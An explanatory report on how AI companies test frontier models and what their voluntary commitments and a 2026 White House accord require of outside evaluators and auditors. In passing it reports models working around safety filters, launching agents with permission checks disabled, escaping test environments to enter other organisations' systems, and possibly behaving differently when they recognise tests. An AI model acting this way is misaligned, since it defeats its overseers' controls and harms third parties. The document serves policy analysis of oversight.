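# Safety Evaluations in Voluntary AI Company Commitments: What They Mean and How Independent They Are

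## What is a safety evaluation, and who carries it out?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or whether its safeguards work. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time) run these evaluations on their own models and have promised governments and the public to do so. Outside organisations also run some. The practice is recent. Companies began publishing policies on it in September 2023, and the British government's testing institute says its own work began that November.

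Companies also test models for commercial reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes by purpose in its *Issue Brief* on the subject between commercial evaluations, which measure performance, and safety evaluations, which measure the potential for harm. The same skill can be relevant to both, since a model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them. The Forum concedes that the border between desirable and dangerous capabilities is sometimes unclear.

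### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company begins training a new frontier model in January, gives it to its own engineers in May and releases it to the public in July. During training, the company saves copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and begins testing them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final view of the risk on the version it plans to release and the trend in test results leading up to it.

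Some of these test versions never reach ordinary customers. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. Anthropic therefore also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. Several of the scores on biological and chemical weapons come from an early helpful-only snapshot and others come from the final model, so the name "Mythos 5.1" refers to more than one version of the model, even within a single chapter.

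In May the engineers began using the model inside the company, possibly to write code, though the public had not heard of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the review before internal use, the monitoring of that use, and unreleased models. Through monitoring, Anthropic's staff found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters, and very rare ones in which it launched other AI agents with their permission checks switched off. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic described them in the system card it released with the model on 1 September.

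A system card is the report that a company publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. Some companies use the older name, model card. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and about forty of those pages cover performance in fields such as programming, law and health care. In the imagined case, the card would appear in July, after the company had added its safeguards and tested the product in the form that customers will use. A company can also publish a card for a model that it does not release to the public. Anthropic did so in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

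Anthropic's risk reports follow a different schedule. Each report covers all of the company's models as of a given date (15 July for the August 2026 report), and a new model does not trigger a new report. So whether outsiders learn about the weeks of internal use before a release depends partly on when the next risk report is due.

Testing can continue after July. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends new tests when a developer makes a significant change, such as connecting the model to web search, and when outsiders find ways to get more out of an unchanged model. One release can also include more than one product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations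 that apply for access to work in those fields. A test of Fable's filters therefore provides no evidence about what a Mythos user can obtain.

A company sets out its plan for this testing in a safety framework, its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. All twelve described measures to limit misuse of a deployed model. Nine addressed when or how often to test, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven committed to testing in a way that would not underestimate what the model can do.

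### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. For example, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a partner. The model scored 0.58, well above the human expert average of 0.221. However, answering questions about a virus is quite different from producing one. Evaluators cannot safely test the harmful act itself, so they use substitutes like this test and must then argue that the results reflect a model's ability to do the real task. Partly for this reason, the AI Security Institute warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

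A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. For example, testers can give a model standing instructions to assert something that its other answers show it knows to be false, and count how often it complies. Mythos 5.1 complied more often than recent Claude models, in cases where the falsehood seemed to do little harm. One reason to doubt such results is that a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The Frontier Model Forum's scheme has no separate heading for propensity tests, although its general definition of a safety evaluation covers "behaviors" as well as capabilities.

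A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. In the simplest version, testers send requests that break the company's rules and count the bad answers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did. The results improved when testers repeated the exercise on claude.ai, the company's consumer website, because the site adds safety instructions to every conversation. Readers who want to know how safe the website is need this second set of results.

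Red-teaming is open-ended probing by people or programs that try to make a model fail or cause harm, and it can serve any of these purposes. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic biological and chemical scenarios with the model's help and to rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it 0. With so few raters and such varied ratings, the result depends a good deal on whom the company invites.

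Evaluators run an uplift study to find out whether a model helps people do more than they already could. This is a controlled trial in which one group uses the model and another uses, for example, only web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the model's contribution, but such trials are slow. In the AI Security Institute's early scheme, a light round of automated tests took a few days, while the deepest tier, with full expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, could take several weeks. The institute planned to reserve that tier for large jumps in capability or worrying results in lower tiers, and it said that tight deadlines before release were a key difficulty.

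### Who does the testing

- Company safety teams do much of the work. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.
- Paid contractors supply labour and special skills. Anthropic engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and commercial firms such as Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics have worked with it on biology tests.
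- Specialist evaluators, non-profits among them, each tend to have a field: METR studies how much models can do on their own and how well companies assess the risk, Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims, and SecureBio works on biological threats.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then addressed before release.
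- The Frontier Model Forum speaks for the industry; it supports safety research and publishes guidance on good practice.
- Researchers with only public access work from what any customer can use or any reader can download. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment is still of this sort.

### Running a test, reviewing, auditing and certifying

METR published four pieces of work on frontier models between 5 and 20 November 2026. They involved different activities, though a newspaper might report each as METR "testing" AI.

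METR ran tests in two cases. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how well publicly available models do AI research. This matters for safety because a model that is good at AI research could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. METR (2026) also examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using ordinary programmatic access, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Running a test produces new evidence about a model's behaviour, but that evidence is limited by the version tested and the time available.

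A reviewer judges somebody else's evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the company's own argument, along with much unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A much shallower review can still be useful. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and checkable the reporting is, and did not evaluate the models directly.

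In an audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. It examines the organisation as much as the model. An auditor might confirm how much computing power went into a training run, read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or interview the staff responsible for raising objections. Brundage and colleagues want audits of this kind to become normal for frontier developers. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that might supply such audits, so they may have an interest in the proposal, though their definition does not depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came close to an audit in its depth of access, but it aimed to estimate how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not to check the company against a standard.

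Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep a pledge worded this way by having an evaluator test a model, without ever opening its practices to an auditor.

Certification would go further than any of these. A certifier declares that a product meets a standard, as with the safety mark on an electrical appliance, and the buyer relies on the mark without reading the test. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, extended this criticism to the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" that had become common by September 2026. She argues that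 companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Her objection is strong for that kind of risk but weaker for narrower claims, such as a company's claim that it ran the tests its framework requires, which an auditor with access to the records could confirm or refute now.

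Outsiders also differ in how freely they can publish. METR drafted the summary of its work on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it, and METR approved the final text. For the assessment of Anthropic's research, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions took place. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of such agreements. When a company reports that its model has been through safety testing, with or without outside help, readers therefore need to know what the testers tested and who was free to report it.

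## What testing have companies promised?

AI companies have made most of their promises about testing in four texts: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the European Union's code of practice of July 2025 and the White House accord of September 2026. To hold a company to any of them, an outsider has to know what the company must test and when, who does the testing, what standard applies, and who learns the result. The texts are fairly clear about what to test but much less clear about the standard and the outside testers.

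### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises. The one on testing is "internal and external security testing" of AI systems before release. Independent experts would carry out part of this testing, which would cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and wider effects on society.

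The longer document that the companies agreed to instead commits them to "internal and external red-teaming" of models or systems and, further down, to drawing on independent experts as part of their red-teaming programmes. "External" means only that the tester is outside the company, so it covers a consultancy that the company selects, briefs and pays. The document doesn't settle whether such a consultancy is also independent. The fact sheet alone would lead a reader to expect independent experts to run some of the tests. Under the longer document, a company could arguably hire contractors to do the external testing and only consult a few independent experts, such as academic biologists, about what to look for.

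The document is more specific about subject matter. Companies were to give significant attention to:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

However, the document does not specify how hard testers must try or which results should delay a release, and it describes model evaluation as still an open area of science. A company could therefore red-team a model, find serious problems and release it anyway without breaking this particular promise.

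The promise covers different models depending on when a company joined. In the July version, the commitments that refer to particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The September version applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced.

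If Cohere had trained a model that was better than all its earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4, the September wording would have committed it to red-teaming the model, but the July wording would not have. The change mattered for this second group because few of its members were competing to build the strongest model in the world, and under the July wording some of them might never have had to test anything. The White House's September fact sheet repeats the July sentences on testing word for word, so a reader who compared only the two fact sheets would miss the change.

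Both versions have gaps. The September version doesn't cover a company's second-best model, even if far more people use it than the best one. The July version doesn't specify whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each new release. If it means July 2023, almost every major model of 2026 is covered. If it means the day of each release, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to test.

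The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model in scope, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, and each company decides which findings those are. The exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, but it also covers the results that outsiders would most want to see.

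The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the administration called them a "bridge to government action". No organization was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them in the meantime. Researchers who later scored the companies' conduct had to write their own criteria.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

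Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul, and others joined later. The signatories included the large American developers and firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Several companies first wrote the frameworks they use today to keep this promise.

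The Seoul text applies to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. It again compares models with those across the industry, but a model now only has to equal the leading ones to be covered.

Companies promised to assess risks across the life of a model, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The 2023 fact sheet mentioned only testing before release. Testing during training matters because a company's own staff may use a model for months before any customer does, and someone could steal a model that the company never releases. The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to do this earlier testing.

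In Seoul, companies also agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to assess whether a model has crossed them. If a company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. This is stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments. But each company judges whether its own models have reached the thresholds. It also sets the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government as appropriate, so two companies could make the same promise and set very different limits.

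The passage on outside evaluation is weaker. It says risk assessments "should" consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", and names independent third-party evaluators and home governments as possible sources. On a plain reading, this advises companies to consider such results if they exist, but doesn't oblige them to commission an outside evaluation. Elsewhere, the signatories affirm internal and external red-teaming as current best practice, so a company that used no outsiders at all would be out of step with the text as a whole, though it would be hard to identify a sentence it had broken.

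The signatories must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of the models, judge whether the safety framework is adequate, and check whether the company follows it. The last of these would amount to an audit. The duty is only to explain, so a company could meet it by stating publicly that outsiders do none of the three. That statement would still have some value, because customers and journalists could then ask why.

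Companies can make two exceptions to the general promise of public transparency. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company does this weighing itself. It should still share more detailed information with trusted actors, including its home government, again "as appropriate". Some companies have separate agreements with government institutes for testing models before release, which go further than the Seoul commitments require.

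### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary in a narrower sense. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the EU's binding AI Act requires all providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they are meeting these duties, while those that don't sign must show this by other means. The Act presumes that a model is in the most capable class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how it compares with rival models.

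The safety chapter of the Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the EU market, and lighter tests at set points during development. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full ability roughly as well as a realistic attacker would.

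Unlike the 2023 and Seoul texts, the Code makes outside testing the default. Besides running its own evaluations, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies.

A company needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risk is already acceptable. Broadly, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks for that risk, must not create a materially different route to harm, and must have no known design difference likely to raise the risk. For example, if a company has put its flagship model through the full process and then releases a smaller version that does no better on biology benchmarks, there is little reason for an expert to spend weeks evaluating the smaller model's biological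 risk. The weak point is that the company usually makes the comparison itself, using the kind of quick test most likely to miss something.

The other exception applies when a company searches for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The search must start early, and the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company may then proceed without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An exception like this is probably necessary while few organisations can do this work. But because the company sets the terms of the offer, the exception also gives it an incentive to make them unattractive. An evaluator may decline if the schedule is too short or the access too limited, and the company could then use the exception.

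To count as qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect confidential information. These conditions alone would not exclude an evaluator that depended on the company for most of its income.

Signatories must define in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and they may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limits, but here it must send its reasoning and results to the European Commission's AI Office in a report on the model, and officials there can question it. For the public, signatories need only publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive material or details that would weaken their safeguards.

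Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act's duties still apply to Meta if it puts a covered model on the EU market.

The legal force behind the Code grew in 2026. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. At the end of 2026, a company that ignores the Code's rule on outside evaluators faces no penalty for that alone,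 but it may have to persuade a regulator that it has met the Act's requirements in some other way.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the European code, did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. The accord's main author was Zuckerberg, whose company had refused to sign the European code. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports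 that he had the idea at a state dinner the week before and then circulated the draft.

The text is about a page long. Most of its wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to put in place four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
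2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor or evaluator, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

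*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the clause about hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had described incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In these cases the safety tests themselves created the danger, a problem that none of the earlier promises had dealt with directly.

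In 2023 companies promised that outsiders would probe models, whereas the Accord has an outsider assess whether the company's controls work. A good assessor might need to test a model to do this, for example by trying to get a dangerous request past a filter. But an assessor could also read procedures, interview staff and inspect logs without measuring what the model can do. The Accord's scope is also wider, because the controls must operate during training as well as after release. An outside check of them could therefore reach models that the public has never heard of.

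It is doubtful that the Accord asks for much beyond existing practice. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's measures, and the leading developers had controls of the kind it describes. Those controls sometimes failed. The OpenAI model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The outside check of whether controls work "as intended" is aimed at this kind of failure and is probably the most useful part of the Accord.

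### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord set no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the White House published deadlines that evening. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the Accord, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

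The December wording differs from the Accord's in ways that could matter. In September, companies could use an auditor or an evaluator, either of which had to be independent. In December, they agreed to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety". This removes the option of an evaluator, which could make the duty stricter, but it also omits the word "independent". The task is different too, since the Accord involved assessing whether a company's controls work, not monitoring the safety of a model. The December text is a press statement, so it may simply be a loose summary, and the Accord presumably still applies. But a company could now choose whichever of the two texts is easier to satisfy.

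The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditor is to be in place a month before the minimum standards are and may start with no settled standards to audit against. It could use that month to prepare or to tell the company that the draft standards are too weak, but it could also end up helping to write the standards by which it later judges its client. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the deadlines include no date by which the auditors must finish. The board committee may therefore meet to review compliance before any auditor has reported.

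Even with the deadlines, five things remain undefined.

An auditor needs no licence or qualification. An accounting firm, a specialist testing organisation such as METR and a new start-up could all fill the role, and they would do very different work.

The Accord has no rules on which auditors count as independent. It does not specify whether an auditor may also sell consulting to the company, hold its shares or depend on it for most of its income. American stock exchanges, by contrast, have rules on which directors of listed companies count as independent.

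Under the Accord, the controls must work "as intended", and each company decides what its own controls are intended to do. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would meet this standard if it stopped half of them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could also use an existing outside framework, such as the audit framework Deutscher mentions, which the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. The Accord does not adopt that framework or any other.

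The auditor's report goes to a committee of the board. The signatories say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but they do not promise to publish any findings. The plan for internal controls is the only December item that includes a promise to announce anything, so a company could hire its auditor on time without disclosing the auditor's name.

A company meets the December deadline by signing an audit contract. The audit could take six weeks or two years, and the company could release several models before it ends.

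### Voluntary promises and binding rules

The Accord revived an old argument about whether such promises are worth having. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

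The best argument for this approach is speed. If the press accounts are right, the Accord went from an idea to six signatures in about a week, and its first deadlines fall three months after that. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them, and the Commission could not enforce them until more than five years after the proposal. Because a test can become too easy within months, a law that prescribed particular tests could soon require the wrong ones, while companies can revise a pledge at their next meeting.

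A pledge can also get companies to accept in principle what they would fight in a bill. Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start" that the whole industry could join. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, the signatories' most prominent advocate of slowing AI development, also called it a start. In the text, the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations. On that view, the Accord is a trial run that will later let lawmakers see which parts worked.

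Critics of voluntary promises reply that a pledge without an enforcer means little, because it is weakest when it matters most. If an outside evaluator asks for another month with a model while a rival is about to release its own, a company that agrees to wait may lose customers, but one that refuses faces no penalty under the Accord. Under a law, the rival would have to wait too. A pledge also binds only the companies that sign it, and large ones can easily stay out, as Microsoft and Amazon have.

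The US Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce these promises indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and plainly ignoring a safety promise might count as deception. But the more loosely a promise is worded, the harder it is to prove that the company broke it. For example, it would be easier to prove that a company broke a promise of "an evaluation by METR of every new model before release" than a promise to use an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which could describe almost any arrangement.

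Speed is also less of an advantage than it first appears. Companies signed quickly because the text left the difficult matters for later, and two months passed before they agreed on dates. Law can be flexible too. The AI Act sets out general duties and leaves the details of testing to the Code, which is easier to revise. A binding rule may also be less durable than a promise. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which were meant to lead to regulation, remained in place on paper.

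The disagreement is partly about what would have happened without the Accord. If the realistic alternative in September 2026 was no federal rule, a weak pledge with a deadline was an improvement. If the pledge relieves pressure on Congress to pass something stronger, it could do harm. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented the Accord as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility", which is a reason to expect it to relieve that pressure. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start, which suggests it may not. At the state level, California and New York have passed binding laws that require large developers to disclose some safety information.

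A promise has to be public before anyone can hold a company to it. In August 2026 the government and leading AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework for frontier models, but its text is private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The four public texts compare as follows.

| | What must companies test? | When? | Who tests? | Against what standard? | Who learns the result? |
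|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023** | Models stronger than the industry's frontier (July) or the company's own best (September), for misuse, security and societal risks | For each major public release; the fact sheets specify before release | The company and external red-teamers, drawing on independent experts | None | The public, minus findings that the company judges irresponsible to publish |
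| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Models that match or exceed the most advanced, for severe risks | Before deployment; before and during training "as appropriate" | The company; outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Thresholds that the company sets | The public, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets; governments may see more |
| **EU Code of Practice, 2025** | Models with systemic risk, for four named risks and any others the company identifies | Before release in the EU, with lighter tests during development | The company and independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Risk levels that the company defines and the AI Office can question | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
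| **White House Accord, 2026** | The company's controls on its frontier models | Controls run during training and deployment; companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether controls work "as intended"; minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | A committee of the company's board; no promise to publish |

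## What do companies mean when they report that a model was tested?

The public commitments let companies set most of the testing standard themselves, so the value of a promise to test depends on what each company reports afterwards. Those reports can usually be summarized as "We tested the model before release and found acceptable risk." This can be true and still give a reader little information, because the company chooses which version to test, how hard the testers try, what counts as a release and how much risk is acceptable.

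### Which version of the model?

Companies have good reason to test a model both with and without its safeguards, but readers can easily mix up the results.

In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic first wrote that it had run all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot. Two pages later, it mentioned that several of the scores on biological and chemical weapons came from an early helpful-only snapshot. A reader who stopped at the first statement would misunderstand which snapshot the biologists tested.

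Removing the safeguards normally makes a test stricter, but here it may have made it more lenient. The red-teamers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, downplayed practical obstacles until challenged, and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Because of weaknesses like these, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. But part of the evidence came from the helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspected the weaknesses were somewhat worse than in the model it was about to release. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

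The version matters for safeguard tests too. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor), it left out the extra safeguards it applies in the product. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That is a worrying result for the model on its own, but someone who tried the same requests on the product would also have to get past the extra safeguards.

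### How hard did the testers try?

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, retries or training. A low score means little unless the reader knows how much elicitation the testers did, because a careless test can give a capable model the same score as a weak one.

One of Anthropic's biology tests shows how much the effort put into testing can matter. The model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the results for others, and then designs new sequences meant to score as high as possible. The standard version allowed two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A longer version allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and included eight graded reports on an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the longer version. A well-funded team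 could give the model weeks and a record of the team's own failures, so even the longer test may underestimate what the model could do for them.

Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced researchers are prone to mistakes when trying to get the most scientific help from a model. Better prompts and tools reduced some of the weaknesses its testers found, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. It is safest to treat scores like these as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

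Companies can also use a model on a larger scale than they tested. OpenAI set out its precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. A Japanese press account of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI keeps especially tight control during research partly because researchers sometimes build larger systems than customers get, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A test of one agent working for two hours is weak evidence about what 10,000 of them could do together.

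Outsiders can judge elicitation only if the company describes it. STREAM, a checklist by researchers for reports on chemical and biological tests, covers elicitation and other items such as human comparison scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three company reports from spring 2025. Anthropic's 2026 card gives the time limits, token allowances and number of attempts for its sequence-design tests, so readers can at least see where more effort might have changed the result.

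### What can a failed attempt rule out?

Suppose testers ask a model 30 times to carry out a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

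A model that succeeds on almost 10% of attempts would still fail every trial in about 5% of 30-trial tests. "No successes in 30 trials" therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 10%. With no successes in 300 trials, the bound falls to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate bound.

The bound shrinks slowly as trials are added, which favours tests that a computer can run and grade. A company can run 300 automated trials overnight, but it can't easily recruit 300 virologists. Anthropic sampled eight attempts per model on its RNA task. The formula doesn't apply directly to that task because its scores are graded, but on a pass-or-fail task, eight failures in a row would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 31%.

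The number of attempts also changes the meaning of a partial success. If a model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, the chance that it fails all ten of ten independent attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. One company could report 20% and another 89% for the same ability.

The higher figure matters more when the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who wants to break into a computer sees at once whether an attack worked and can try again with little effort. Someone with ten protocols for producing a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find the one that works, if any does, so the single-attempt figure is more informative in that case. The 89% figure also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a particular fact, it will probably fail all ten times.

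A persistent attacker can also succeed against a model that passed a large test. The 300 trials without a successful attack in the example could not rule out a success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A company's pass mark can hide the same problem. Firms that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and one test measures whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of the ten viruses in the test. That was well below even the "low concern" level, which required meeting all five criteria for all ten viruses, although an attacker needs only one. This mismatch probably matters little here, because Anthropic doubts the test itself. The grading can accept designs that would never produce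 a working virus and reject some that might, and Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards.

### Before which release?

A frontier model reaches more people in stages, so "before release" can refer to more than one point in time. OpenAI distinguishes three stages, according to 日本時事新聞. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet. In internal deployment, staff use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. In external deployment, OpenAI offers the model widely to people and organisations outside the company. A safety review of the model and its safeguards precedes each move to the next stage.

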